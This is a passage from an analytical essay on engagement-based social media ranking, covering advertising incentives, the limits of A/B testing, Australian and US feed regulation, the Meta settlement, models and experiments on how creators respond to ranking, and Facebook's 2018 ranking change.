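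A stronger reply is that a ranking change can keep working. One-off treatments, such as a conversation or a quiz, reduce polarization by an average of 5.4 degrees, but the effect wears off, whereas a feed can influence every user slightly every day. The final survey came more than three months after most participants' treatment began, so novelty is unlikely to explain the whole result.

The team also concludes that the 1.5-degree change reversed about two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarization, which has averaged about 0.6 degrees a year. The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison with yearly increases makes the effect sound bigger than it is, because a year's rise is small compared with the 40-degree gap between the parties. The 1.5-degree change also isn't directly comparable with the 2.11 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, since they measured warmth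 towards the other party rather than that gap.

Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no detectable effect on polarization from chronological feeds, fewer reshares or fewer posts from like-minded sources. The Challenge team thinks this is because those experiments changed where posts came from or how they spread, but didn't select posts that bridge divides. That would also explain Piccardi and colleagues' result, since they selected posts based on content.

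A small benefit has to be weighed against a ranker's other effects. Add News reduced polarization but worsened people's experience by more, measured in standard deviations. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic looks more promising because it had no significant effect on experience and increased time on X, though it reduced time on Facebook and Reddit. Members of the team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source recommender for Bluesky and related apps, which could bring such rankers to people's phones.

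## Why platforms optimise for engagement

Some of the rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced the time people spent on a platform, which would discourage most companies from adopting them. The largest social platforms make most of their money from advertising, and they can show more ads to someone who stays longer, even if that person later regrets staying.

### From advertising revenue to ranking weights

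An advertising platform's daily revenue is roughly

revenue = daily users × minutes per user × ads per minute × price per ad

Suppose 100 million people use an app for 30 minutes a day and see one ad every two minutes, and advertisers pay one cent per ad. The app earns $15 million a day, or about $5.5 billion a year. A ranking change that adds 0.1% to viewing time, less than two seconds per person per day, brings in another $5.5 million a year. Meta, which earns most of its revenue from advertising, had total revenue of $201 billion in 2025, according to Newsday, and 0.1% of that is about $200 million.

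Revenue doesn't rise quite in proportion to the time users spend on a platform. Someone who sees 30 shoe ads won't buy twice as many shoes as someone who sees 15, so the extra ads are worth less. Advertisers also dislike appearing next to offensive posts. Cunningham and colleagues list satisfying advertisers as one reason platforms give quality scores some weight.

In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham writes that company leaders care most about long-run retention and would generally give up a lot of engagement for a small gain in retention, but individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement. A team with a deadline in six months needs to see results well before then.

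Short tests also let a team try more ideas. A team that runs one test at a time can fit 26 two-week tests into a year, but only four three-month tests. Small gains from many tests add up. A hundred launches that each added 0.066% to sessions, as one of Instagram's ranking terms did at first, would together add 6.8% if the gains lasted.

Finding the weights that maximise retention is harder. X's model predicts fifteen actions, and trying just three values for each action's weight would mean testing more than 14 million combinations. Cunningham and colleagues report that engineers can explore only a small part of the possible combinations, because each experiment needs many users and a long time. Past data give more precise estimates but can mislead. For example, people who write many comments may return often because they already love the app. If so, showing other people posts that provoke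 comments won't make those people return more often.

Engineers can fall back on rules of thumb. Workshop participants thought that actions requiring effort or intent, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, are more valuable for retention than a quick like. That seems plausible, but it helps explain how replies can get large weights even though some are angry, since writing an angry reply also takes effort.

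### Why engagement wins on measurement

A platform can immediately record how long users view each post it shows them, without asking them anything. This gives it more data, and sooner, than any other signal.

Surveys are much weaker evidence about any one post. One platform at the workshop reported that its predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, which means they explained only about 4% of the variation, though it did better in some cases. The answers can also be uninformative. Several participants found it hard to get anything but a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and "worth your time" is such an easy standard to meet that it barely separates decent posts from excellent ones. YouTube has used a scale of mostly positive options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", which gives people more ways to distinguish between videos they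 like.

Survey questions about the whole app are even harder to use. In 2018, Facebook made one of its largest ranking changes, to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, but the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by only 0.5%. An internal document from 2020 described such measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

A calculation shows how much this matters for a launch test. A common rule is that each of the two groups in a test needs about

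n = 16σ² / δ²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of the measure and δ is the smallest change the test should reliably detect. Suppose a new ranking term raises clicks from 20 to 20.2 per person per day, with a standard deviation of 30. Detecting that takes 360,000 people per group. Suppose the same term also raises the share of people who return the next day from 80% to 80.05%. The standard deviation is now 0.4 and the change is 0.0005, so the test needs about 10 million people per group. A medium-sized platform could easily detect the extra clicks and have no idea whether more people were coming back.

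Engagement signals are plentiful, which is a good reason to use them, but scarcer signals can still be useful and shouldn't be left out. Facebook found in 2022 that people used positive reactions about 200 times as often as negative ones. Yet when engineers used light negative feedback, such as clicking the X in the corner of a post, to predict dislikes and added those predictions to the ranking, a "worth your time" survey measure rose by 3.3%.

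### What happens without engagement ranking

Companies also have direct evidence that ranking by engagement increases the time people spend on their platforms. An internal Facebook document from 2018, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, describes an experiment that gave users a semi-chronological feed. Time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the experiment ended. Ten days was probably too short to show the full effect, since a similar feed cut time on Facebook by an average of 20% over three months in 2020.

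Twitter ran a much longer comparison, keeping a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, when it introduced engagement ranking. A 2022 paper found that this holdout group saw about 38% fewer posts per day. The number of posts seen doesn't measure visits, and a chronological feed can run out of new posts, unlike a feed that includes recommendations from strangers. But several platforms at the workshop reported that their own long-term holdout groups had substantially lower retention and spent less time on the platform, and that these effects lasted for months or years.

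These experiments are strong evidence against removing ranking if the aim is to keep people using an app, but weaker evidence for using engagement as the objective. The ordinary feeds also used quality scores and many other terms, while the "chronological" feeds usually kept some filters for quality and variety. The experiments therefore compared a system that engineers had spent years improving with a very simple one. A fairer test would compare engagement ranking with a feed tuned just as carefully for survey answers or some other objective.

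On 10 September 2026, while Australia was consulting on a law about feeds, Instagram head Adam Mosseri told Australian journalists that engagement can fall by as much as 50% on a chronological feed and that satisfaction scores drop sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). He also expected creators to suffer, because they rely on the app to reach an audience (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms*).

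Constantin replies that Australian legislators see heavy use as the harm, so the fall in engagement is the result they want. Hutchinson similarly argues in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (2026) that less engagement is bad for companies that earn money from it but may be good for society.

That answers the point about engagement but not the one about satisfaction. If people like Instagram much less without ranking, they may spend less time on it partly because they miss things they wanted to see. A sharp drop in satisfaction would be surprising, though, because platforms at the workshop agreed that most ranking changes barely affect it, and Milli and colleagues found that Twitter users wanted the posts in their engagement feeds only slightly more than those in their chronological ones. Instagram may be different, since many people use it to watch videos by strangers.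 Meta could help settle this by publishing the satisfaction scores and explaining whether those users chose the chronological feed or the company assigned them to it.

### Gains that turn into losses

A change that raises engagement at first can lower it later. Facebook tested this by randomly assigning some users to a ranking formula with fewer quality terms. The biggest difference came from switching off the terms that gave lower rankings to clickbait and "ad farms" (sites that exist mainly to show ads). After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users.

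As a hypothetical example, suppose dropping the quality terms makes each user view 0.4% more posts immediately but drives away an extra 0.05% of users every month. After two weeks, viewing per user is up 0.4% and the platform has lost only about 0.025% of its users, so the launch test looks like a clear success. After eight months, the loss of users cancels the gain. After two years, total viewing is down by about 0.8%, and the team that launched the change may have moved on to other work.

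YouTube found the reverse pattern when it lowered the ranking of videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was growing relative to a holdout. A team that judged changes by two weeks of engagement could easily have rejected YouTube's change and approved removing Facebook's quality terms.

The likely explanation is that people gradually learn what a feed is like. Someone who clicks on a misleading headline adds to engagement that day, but may open the app less often after enough disappointments. The published evidence for this is thin. The YouTube result comes from an executive's account and the two-year Facebook result from a journalist's book, and companies have more reason to talk about quality improvements that worked than about those that didn't.

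If these results are typical, a company could serve both its users and itself by running longer tests. Longer tests keep some users on a worse feed if the new system is better, and a holdout that excludes a year of changes can't show which of them helped. But these drawbacks seem modest for a company with billions of users, which could keep a small share of them in several holdouts.

Longer tests would not remove every conflict. Cunningham writes that nudity, hate speech and partisan posts, unlike clickbait and spam, often raise retention as well as engagement. Even a company that valued future profit as much as present profit would therefore have a commercial reason to show them. Companies limit such posts anyway because of pressure from advertisers, app stores, politicians and their own employees. They often do so indirectly, for example by giving a lower rank to posts with a feature that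 is common in partisan posts, because openly judging political content also attracts complaints.

### Whether subscriptions would help

Subscriptions would weaken the link between viewing time and revenue. In the earlier example, an extra half hour of viewing brings in 15 cents from ads. A subscriber pays $10 a month with or without that half hour, so the company mainly needs them to think the service is worth keeping. This may favour better recommendations, because in the experiment that compared people's actual and ideal preferences, people were more willing to pay for a service that matched their ideals.

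Subscription companies also have reason to track viewing time, because people who stop watching tend to stop paying. They face the same measurement problem as other platforms, since cancellations are rare and come late while clicks are immediate. Selling an ad-free version of an existing app may change even less about how content is ranked. If most users still see ads and the company ranks everyone's feed with the same weights, those weights will continue to suit advertising.

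### Laws on feeds

Lawmakers can limit what a company gains from engagement or let users opt out of engagement ranking. The European Union does the second by requiring platforms to offer a feed without profiling, though it doesn't require that feed to be the default.

Defaults strongly affect how many people use a setting. According to a 2021 Meta document quoted in a Massachusetts lawsuit, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Research on Twitter in 2022 found that between 1% and 10% of users opted out of the algorithmic feed. If so few people use an alternative feed, a company can offer it to everyone and lose little advertising revenue.

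Australia has gone further. Its Parliament passed the Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026 on 25 November (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). The government's plan for feeds, set out in *My feed, My Way* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), requires platforms to notify new and existing users and let them choose whether their default feed shows personalised recommendations or the friends and creators they follow. The choice is for people over 16, because Australia already bars younger teenagers from social media.

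A prompt that everyone sees should attract more people than a tab that few look for, though people often dismiss notifications without reading them. Almost half of Americans surveyed by YouGov said they preferred chronological feeds. *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that most experts wanted a stricter rule that would keep ranked feeds off unless people turned them on.

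Australia's online safety law doesn't yet give users a new feed setting. According to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026), Parliament gave the communications minister power to decide which services must offer one and how the controls should work. The government has also announced a 12-month transition for the wider duty of care, which requires companies to address foreseeable risks of serious harm.

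The minister's rules could determine whether the choice affects the ranking objective. GeekRadar points out that the alternative feed limits which accounts' posts appear but leaves their order open. A platform could show only posts from followed accounts and still put the ones most likely to draw a reply at the top. That would remove provocative posts from strangers but keep the incentive to rank a friend's angry post above a dull one. Requiring newest-first order would prevent this, though it would favour people who post often. The minister could also let platforms rank the alternative feed by something other than engagement, but someone would have to check their formulas.

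UTS (2026), a university in Sydney, criticised the September draft for deeming recommender systems harmful outright for under-16s and leaving little room for nuance. The criticism is fair, because a recommender that picks the clearest explanation of fractions for a 14-year-old has little in common with one that maximises viewing time. A law aimed at what recommenders optimise for would be more precise than one aimed at the technology, but harder to enforce.

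The maximum penalty is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and courts decide the actual amount. For Meta, 5% of 2025 revenue would be about US$10 billion. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports that the final version also lets users sue companies directly for harm, a provision the Greens obtained in exchange for their Senate votes.

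The opposition's communications spokesperson said the law's ideas of harm were undefined and that it threatened free expression. The US government objected to the feed rules in particular. Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, quotes a September submission in which US diplomats opposed "forced chronological feeds or opt-in recommendation systems". Australia's plan lets users keep the ranked feed, so the objection to forced chronological feeds applies only if the minister's rules go further.

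In the United States, courts have had more influence than Congress. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for teenagers' addiction in March 2026, and a New Mexico court ordered Meta in August to pay $1 billion in penalties for endangering children. On 26 August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by 48 states, ending a trial in Oakland after about a week. The deal needed court approval, and lawsuits by individuals and school districts would continue, according to *META REACHES $18B SETTLEMENT WITH STATES* by Ortutay, Chan and Huamani.

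Most of the terms limit how long teenagers use Facebook and Instagram. They include a default limit of two hours a day, a block from midnight to 6 a.m. and pauses after 15, 60 and 90 minutes of continuous scrolling. According to EPIC, a US privacy organisation, teenagers could also choose a non-personalised chronological feed, which parents could make the default. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that an independent auditor would check compliance and that most obligations would last ten years.

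A cap on time changes the incentive only for people who reach it. Meta would gain nothing from making a feed more compelling to a teenager who already uses the full two hours, unless a parent raised the limit. A teenager who spends 40 minutes a day would still bring in more revenue at 60. TechSpot points out that the settlement keeps ranked feeds on by default and leaves targeted advertising to teenagers largely unchanged, so the link between time and revenue remains.

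Besides saving time, the forced pauses might help separate interest from impulse, as Kleinberg and colleagues suggested breaks can. Meta could compare the videos teenagers were watching when they left with those they watched when they came back. This would provide evidence about what they value that ordinary viewing time can't, and Meta could choose to use that evidence to rank videos.

### Competition between platforms

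Competition can discourage a platform from limiting how long people use it. If only Instagram interrupts teenagers after 15 minutes of scrolling, some will switch to TikTok, and Instagram will lose viewing time without those teenagers spending any less time on their phones. If both apps interrupt them, neither will gain much from the other's interruptions. A company may therefore refuse to make a change alone that it would accept if its rivals had to make it too.

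The Meta settlement takes this into account. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026), the company must pay the states $12.19 billion over ten years. This rises to $17.1 billion only if other platforms, which EPIC identifies as TikTok and YouTube, agree to similar safety terms and payments. Meta publicly urged both to adopt similar measures, even though their agreement would cost it another $4.9 billion. Matching restrictions on its rivals may be worth that much to Meta, but calling for higher safety standards is also good publicity, and the rivals may never accept the terms.

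Competition could also push platforms towards feeds that people value more, but only if users notice that another app's feed is better and are willing to move. Many would have to leave behind their friends or the audience they have built up, and the Facebook experiment suggests that people may take more than a month to react even to a feed with more clickbait. A rival that offered a better feed would therefore wait a long time to gain users from it, while one that offered a more compelling feed could see the gain in its next launch test. Legal rules that cover competing apps at the same time, as Australia's could, reduce the disadvantage of changing first.

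## How creators respond to the ranking objective

Platforms aren't the only ones that respond to incentives. Suppose someone who makes videos has 13 hours a week to split between quality, such as research and editing, and attention tricks, such as a teasing title or an opening meant to start a fight. With q hours on quality and g hours on tricks, the week's engagement is

2√q + 3√g

Because of the square roots, each extra hour adds less than the one before. At the best split, one more hour would add the same amount whether spent on quality or tricks, so 1/√q = 1.5/√g, which gives q = 4 and g = 9. If the platform changes its ranking so that tricks earn a third as much, the formula becomes 2√q + √g, and the best split is q = 10.4 and g = 2.6. The time spent on quality more than doubles, although viewers' tastes are the same and the platform hasn't paid the creator anything.

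The supply effect of a new ranking is the change it causes in what creators post. Testing the ranking on last week's videos would miss this effect and show only a change in their order. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people learn from ranking which posts spread, and that this gradually changes the posts available to everyone. An experiment that changes some viewers' feeds for three months can therefore find little effect on their beliefs even if ranking is doing serious harm. This reasoning is valid, but it also means the harm is hard to test for.

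### A contest between creators

The 13-hour example fixes the creator's total effort and assumes that tricks never drive viewers away. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, drop both assumptions. In their model, two or more creators each make one post, choosing its quality q and its tricks g. The paper's main example uses these formulas:

engagement = q + g

cost to the creator = q + γg

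benefit to the user = q − g/t + α

Here γ is between 0 and 1, so tricks take less effort than quality. t is the user's tolerance for tricks, and α is the benefit of a post made with no effort, compared with whatever else the user could be doing. The platform shows the user the post with the highest engagement, excluding any post with a negative benefit because the user wouldn't stay for it. The creator of the chosen post gains 1. All the creators have their effort subtracted from their payoff, as in an auction where losing bidders pay too.

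If creators knew what a rival would post, they could beat it with slightly more effort, so no fixed level of effort is stable. In equilibrium, creators choose their effort at random, and none could gain by changing strategy.

Quality and tricks rise together in this equilibrium. Tricks are the way to raise engagement with the least effort, so creators use as many as the user will tolerate. Beyond that point, each added trick requires more quality to keep the user from leaving. With t = 1 and α = 1, a post with g = 1 needs no quality, one with g = 1.5 needs q = 0.5, and one with g = 2 needs q = 1. The best-researched video can therefore have the most lurid thumbnail. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this pattern holds when all users have the same tolerance. If tolerances differ, it holds among posts aimed at the same type of user, but not necessarily across all posts.

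### When tricks cost more

In this model, quality gets worse when tricks become harder for creators to use. The table gives the averages for the post the user sees, with two creators and t = α = 1.

| Ranking rule | Cost of tricks (γ) | Quality | Benefit to user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Quality alone | any | 0.67 | **1.67** |
| Random | any | 0 | 1 |

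Winning is worth 1, so no creator spends more than 1. If tricks are free, all of the spending goes on quality. If each unit of tricks costs 0.5 (γ = 0.5), the most ambitious post has 4/3 units of tricks, which cost 2/3 and leave 1/3 for quality.

Immorlica and colleagues take this as a reason for platforms to publish their ranking formulas. They argue that creators who can read the formula can put the effort they would have spent working out how to game it into quality instead. The last column of the table gives reason to doubt this. When tricks take no effort, quality rises but the user's benefit falls from 0.08 to 0, because creators add enough tricks to cancel the improvement.

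The result also depends on viewers leaving when tricks outweigh quality. In the 13-hour example, viewers never leave, and doubling the time tricks take raises the time spent on quality from 4 hours to about 6.1. So whether making tricks take longer leads creators to spend more time on quality depends on how audiences react to tricks, which probably differs between a cooking channel and a political one.

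### When random choice does better

In the table, users get less from engagement ranking than from a random choice of posts. Under random ranking, creators gain nothing from effort, so they all make effortless posts, each of which gives users a benefit of α = 1. Under engagement ranking, creators use tricks until most or all of that benefit is gone. Immorlica and colleagues prove that random choice is always better for users if they all have the same tolerance and α is positive. If α is zero or negative, users get no benefit under either rule.

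In a version of the model based on Kleinberg and colleagues' idea of "moreishness", Immorlica and colleagues show that either rule can outperform the other when there are two types of user. In their examples, engagement ranking does better when the two types have fairly similar tolerances and worse when their tolerances are far apart.

These results don't imply that platforms should shuffle their feeds, because the comparison depends on whether posts that took no effort are worth seeing. A friend's holiday photo probably is, but a news report that nobody researched probably isn't. Ranking by quality alone works better than both rules in the table, but platforms can't observe quality directly.

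Immorlica and colleagues prove that ranking by quality can produce more total engagement than ranking by engagement if users' tolerances vary widely. In their model, ranking by engagement then leads each creator to aim at one type of user. Each creator can win only a small part of the audience, and so invests little in quality. This result gives advertising companies a reason to try ranking by quality, though the gain, like other effects on what creators make, wouldn't show up in an ordinary launch test.

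The model's weakest assumption is that users can judge a post before they view it, since clickbait depends on their being unable to. To account for clickbait, the paper suggests treating a negative benefit as the point where the user quits the platform, but people usually quit only after many disappointments.

### Anger and likes on Twitter

Immorlica and colleagues checked the link between quality and tricks in Milli and colleagues' Twitter data, using survey answers from 1,730 participants. They measured a tweet's tricks by how angry its author seemed to the reader, on a scale from 0 to 4, and its quality by its number of likes. The table gives the rank correlations between these two measures.

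| Tweets | Engagement feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Political | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Not political | 0.05 | 0.004 |

All the correlations except the last are statistically significant, but they are weak. A rank correlation of 0.13 accounts for less than 2% of the variation in rank.

The larger problem is that likes are a form of engagement. If anger attracts likes, angry tweets will get more of them even if they are no better made. Engagement ranking will then show those tweets to more people, who add more likes. The data fit the model, but they would fit just as well if anger and quality were unrelated. A better test would have experts rate the tweets for accuracy or effort.

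### Learning what gets likes

Creators in the model know exactly what the ranking rewards, but real creators have to find out, mostly by watching how their posts perform. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) studies this process in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and the rest about a passenger whom United Airlines had forcibly removed from a plane. The researchers trained software to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, combined with blame or a wish to punish.

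When people got twice their usual likes and shares for an outraged tweet, they expressed 2–3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted. The estimate adjusts for how much people tweeted, how many followers they had and how much feedback their other tweets received. The effect was smaller for people with a longer history on Twitter, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked.

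Tweet histories can't prove that the likes caused the outrage, so the team also ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants chose 30 times between posting an outraged political tweet and a neutral one, and the researchers rewarded them for collecting likes. When outraged tweets earned more likes, participants increasingly chose them. In the second experiment, one group earned more likes for neutral tweets and learned to choose those. This suggests that a platform could teach people to post calmly by rewarding calm posts.

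People also copied what they saw. Participants who first scrolled through a feed of mostly outraged tweets were much more likely to begin with an outraged tweet, before they had received any likes. A follow-up study by Brady, Luo and colleagues found that readers thought people who tweeted were more outraged than those people reported being. If people match the anger they perceive, they may imitate a level of anger that few of the people tweeting felt.

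The experiments show that people can learn what gets likes when someone pays them to, but they don't show how much people care about likes when they aren't paid. Srinivasan's *Paying Attention* (2023) studies this using two billion posts on Reddit, where most people earn nothing for posting, and a sample from TikTok. According to the main estimates, which Munger quotes in *On Social Media, Demand Slopes Upwards*, people who went viral posted 183% more per day over the following month, and adding three comments to Reddit users' posts led them to post 15% more.

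Ranking can change the mix of posts that creators supply even if nobody changes their style. Suppose a group of calm writers and a group of angry writers each produce 50 posts a day, and ranking brings the angry group extra attention, which leads them to post 15% more. Angry writers' share of posts then rises from 50% to 53.5%.

### Paying creators for attention

A ranking formula also affects creators' income, even on a platform that pays them nothing, because sponsors generally pay more for a bigger audience. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) cites a projection that US social media creators will get 59% of their 2026 revenue from sponsored content and 24.4% from platforms.

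In their model, a platform funded by advertising gains by showing people some posts that aren't worth their time, because the exposure encourages creators to work harder. Under a mild condition, the platform rewards less able creators with exposure alone and the most able with both exposure and money. As advertising becomes more profitable, viewers' attention becomes too valuable to use as a reward for creators, so the platform pays them more in cash and recommends more relevant posts. But the model assumes that effort always raises quality. If creators can also use tricks, as in the model by Immorlica and colleagues, extra exposure may encourage those instead.

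Creators seem to respond to the details of payment schemes. From May 2023, TikTok's Creativity Program paid eligible US creators for videos longer than a minute. Corso, Pierri and de Francisci Morales (2024), in *Conspiracy Theories and Where to Find Them on TikTok*, compared random samples of about 10,000 videos each from the month before the program began and the month after. The share of long videos rose from 0.39% to 1.03%, while the share of conspiracy videos stayed about the same. Other changes at the time could explain some of the rise, and almost 99% of videos were still too short to qualify.

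A field experiment in Kenya provides much stronger evidence. Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues (*Incentivizing Engagement*, 2025) worked with a news site whose freelance writers chose their own topics and earned 100 shillings, about a dollar, per article. For five months from September 2017, 72 randomly chosen writers stayed on that rate and 74 switched to pay per click. Under pay per click, an article earned nothing below 400 views and needed 800 to earn 100 shillings. The table's pay-per-click figures are the pay-per-article averages plus the estimated effect of the switch.

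| | Pay per article | Pay per click |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per writer per day | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| Views per article | 1,320 | 5,245 |
| Share about politics | 35% | 68% |
| Share about national news | 38% | 57% |
| Share with a toxicity score above 0.1 | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Editors' rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.69 | 2.65 |

Writers paid per click got about four times as many views per article and roughly twice as many per day, despite publishing far less. Their articles were also more negative in tone. All the differences in the table are statistically significant except the one in editors' ratings.

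Editors rated the articles on accuracy, depth, impartiality and style, and were told to ignore likely popularity. Writers paid per click spent 25% longer on each article, but their ratings neither improved nor got significantly worse, so the extra time probably went into attracting readers. The clearest loss was in local coverage. These writers appear to have published about half as many political articles as the other writers, but less than a fifth as many local ones. Politics took a larger share of their output mainly because they published so little local news.

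Kenya held a disputed presidential election just before the experiment and a rerun during it, so political stories were unusually attractive. The new contract was also risky and cut writers' total earnings by 49%, which probably explains much of the fall in output. Output might not fall as much on a platform that paid more.

Writers who seek attention may leave out accurate information without making more mistakes. Serra-Garcia (2026), in *The Attention-Information Trade-Off*, hired 149 freelancers to summarise scientific papers. Depending on their group, they could earn a $5 bonus if a reader answered questions about the research correctly, chose to read more, or thought the summary would be shared most. Writers in the last two groups included 0.6 to 0.8 fewer accurate pieces of information per summary than those in the first, out of about 4.3. They filled the space with material that wasn't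 in the papers, but made no more factual errors about the research.

Summaries written to attract attention raised the share of readers who clicked for more from 20% to about 25%, and those readers learned more. But most readers didn't click, and their share of correct answers was 6 to 7 percentage points lower. When Serra-Garcia gave the language model GPT-3.5 the same goals, its summaries changed in similar ways but to a lesser degree, so automating the writing wouldn't remove the problem.

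Creators can also be wrong about what attracts an audience. In *The effects of an experimental attention economy on the production and consumption of news headlines*, writers paid per click produced more headlines that were incomplete or didn't match the story, but these headlines didn't get more clicks. The Kenyan writers were also bad at predicting their articles' views, and per-click pay didn't improve their predictions. What creators produce therefore depends partly on what they believe the ranking rewards, and an engagement objective can encourage clickbait that doesn't increase engagement.

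### Facebook's 2018 change

The best-known case of a supply effect on a real platform began in January 2018, when Facebook changed its ranking to favour meaningful social interactions, or MSI. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used internal documents to reconstruct what followed for the Wall Street Journal. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the change would strengthen bonds between friends and family and that he expected people to spend less time on the site. According to the documents, Facebook was also worried about a decline in comments and original posts.

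Under the new system, a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30. Facebook adjusted the points for how closely people were connected, and ranked posts to encourage as many points as possible. CNN quotes an internal note from December 2017 in which staff asked how they could set the weights through rigorous research in little more than a month. A Facebook spokeswoman said that the company had drawn on a lot of research and tested several versions, and that the new system was not a "sea change" because the feed already took likes, comments and shares into account.

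In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its feed rewarded divisive posts. His example was the BuzzFeed list "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked documents, lists a comment as worth 15 to 30 points, depending on its length, and a reshare as worth 5. At the minimum of 15 points a comment, the list earned about 305,000 points before adjustments, the same as 305,000 likes would earn. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

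Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

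The change also had benefits. Posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful. Comments declined more slowly, and tests in August 2018 mostly showed more people using Facebook each day. But when data scientists surveyed users that summer, many felt their feeds had got worse.

Facebook's staff proposed several fixes, including reducing a term that favoured posts likely to collect comments and shares as they passed down a chain of reshares. In early tests on civic and health posts, this reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely but didn't want to launch it if it substantially reduced meaningful social interactions (MSI). By September 2020, Facebook had cut the weight of an emoji reaction from 5 points to at most 2.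 In 2021, it said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

Political parties complained that the ranking change had made their own posts more negative. Facebook replied publicly that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed, and that the change hadn't caused them. That reply is reasonable, but it addresses a broader claim than the one the parties made.

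### What the Facebook documents cannot prove

The documents show that publishers and political parties in several countries believed the new ranking rewarded attacks, and that Facebook's researchers took their concerns seriously. The documents are much weaker evidence of how much posts changed, or why. The Polish figure is one unnamed party's estimate of its own behaviour, and a party that has become more negative has an incentive to blame the algorithm. Peretti also had an interest in getting the change reversed, because BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018.

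Other things were changing at the same time. Hagey and Horwitz report that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, but those clashes would have made people angrier under any ranking formula. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report that Facebook's change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion and guns, but also a 2017 report that highly political publishers were already especially good at making readers angry.

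The published documents are also incomplete. Gizmodo, which released some of them, calls them "unfiltered, if fragmented". Accounts of the points differ too. The Journal gives some reshares 30 points, while *How Facebook Fills the Feed* mentions only 5. The internal tests that Hagey and Horwitz describe measured how posts spread and how people used Facebook, but not whether parties wrote different posts.

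Still, I doubt the parties imagined the whole effect, because the Kenyan writers changed their topics and tone in a randomised experiment.

Facebook could test directly whether the reshare term makes political parties more negative. It has the parties' posts, and it had already reduced the term in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar, before it considered doing so more widely. If parties in those countries became less negative than parties elsewhere, that would be far better evidence than anything in the documents.

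## Whether engagement ranking selects lower-quality content

Ranking could lower the quality of a feed by picking worse posts from those available, even if creators never changed what they posted. Whether it does depends partly on what "quality" means. When researchers gave some Facebook users a chronological feed in 2020, those users saw more posts from untrustworthy sources but fewer uncivil posts. Facebook's usual ranking was therefore better than chronological order on trustworthiness and worse on civility.

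### How researchers measure quality

Most studies of news rate publishers rather than individual articles, because nobody can fact-check millions of articles. This is usually sensible, but it misclassifies accurate articles on conspiracy sites as low quality and mistaken articles in respected newspapers as high quality.

Facebook has used professional raters to score individual posts on whether they inform, connect or entertain, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Other measures count posts that break a platform's rules or come close to breaking them, such as tweets that Twitter classed as "marginally abusive". Surveys ask users to judge posts themselves, for example as "good for the world" or "bad for the world".

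These measures can disagree because they detect different faults. An angry but accurate article about a real scandal scores well on reliability and badly on civility, and a polite post about a fake cancer cure does the reverse. Users also can't report faults they don't notice, so someone who believes in the fake cure may well call the post good for the world.

### Comparing posts by the same person

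*Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) examines 10,966,502 posts that linked to news sites, mostly from January 2024. The posts came from X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. The researchers scored each site's quality from 0 to 1 using ratings of 11,520 web domains, which combine six sets of judgments by fact-checkers, journalists and academics. They counted likes and reshares as engagement.

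They compared each user's posts only with other posts by the same user. An invented example with two accounts shows why this matters.

| Account | Reliable links | Likes per reliable link | Unreliable links | Likes per unreliable link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 90 | 500 | 10 | 535 |
| Small | 10 | 10 | 90 | 10.7 |
| Both together | 100 | **451** | 100 | **63** |

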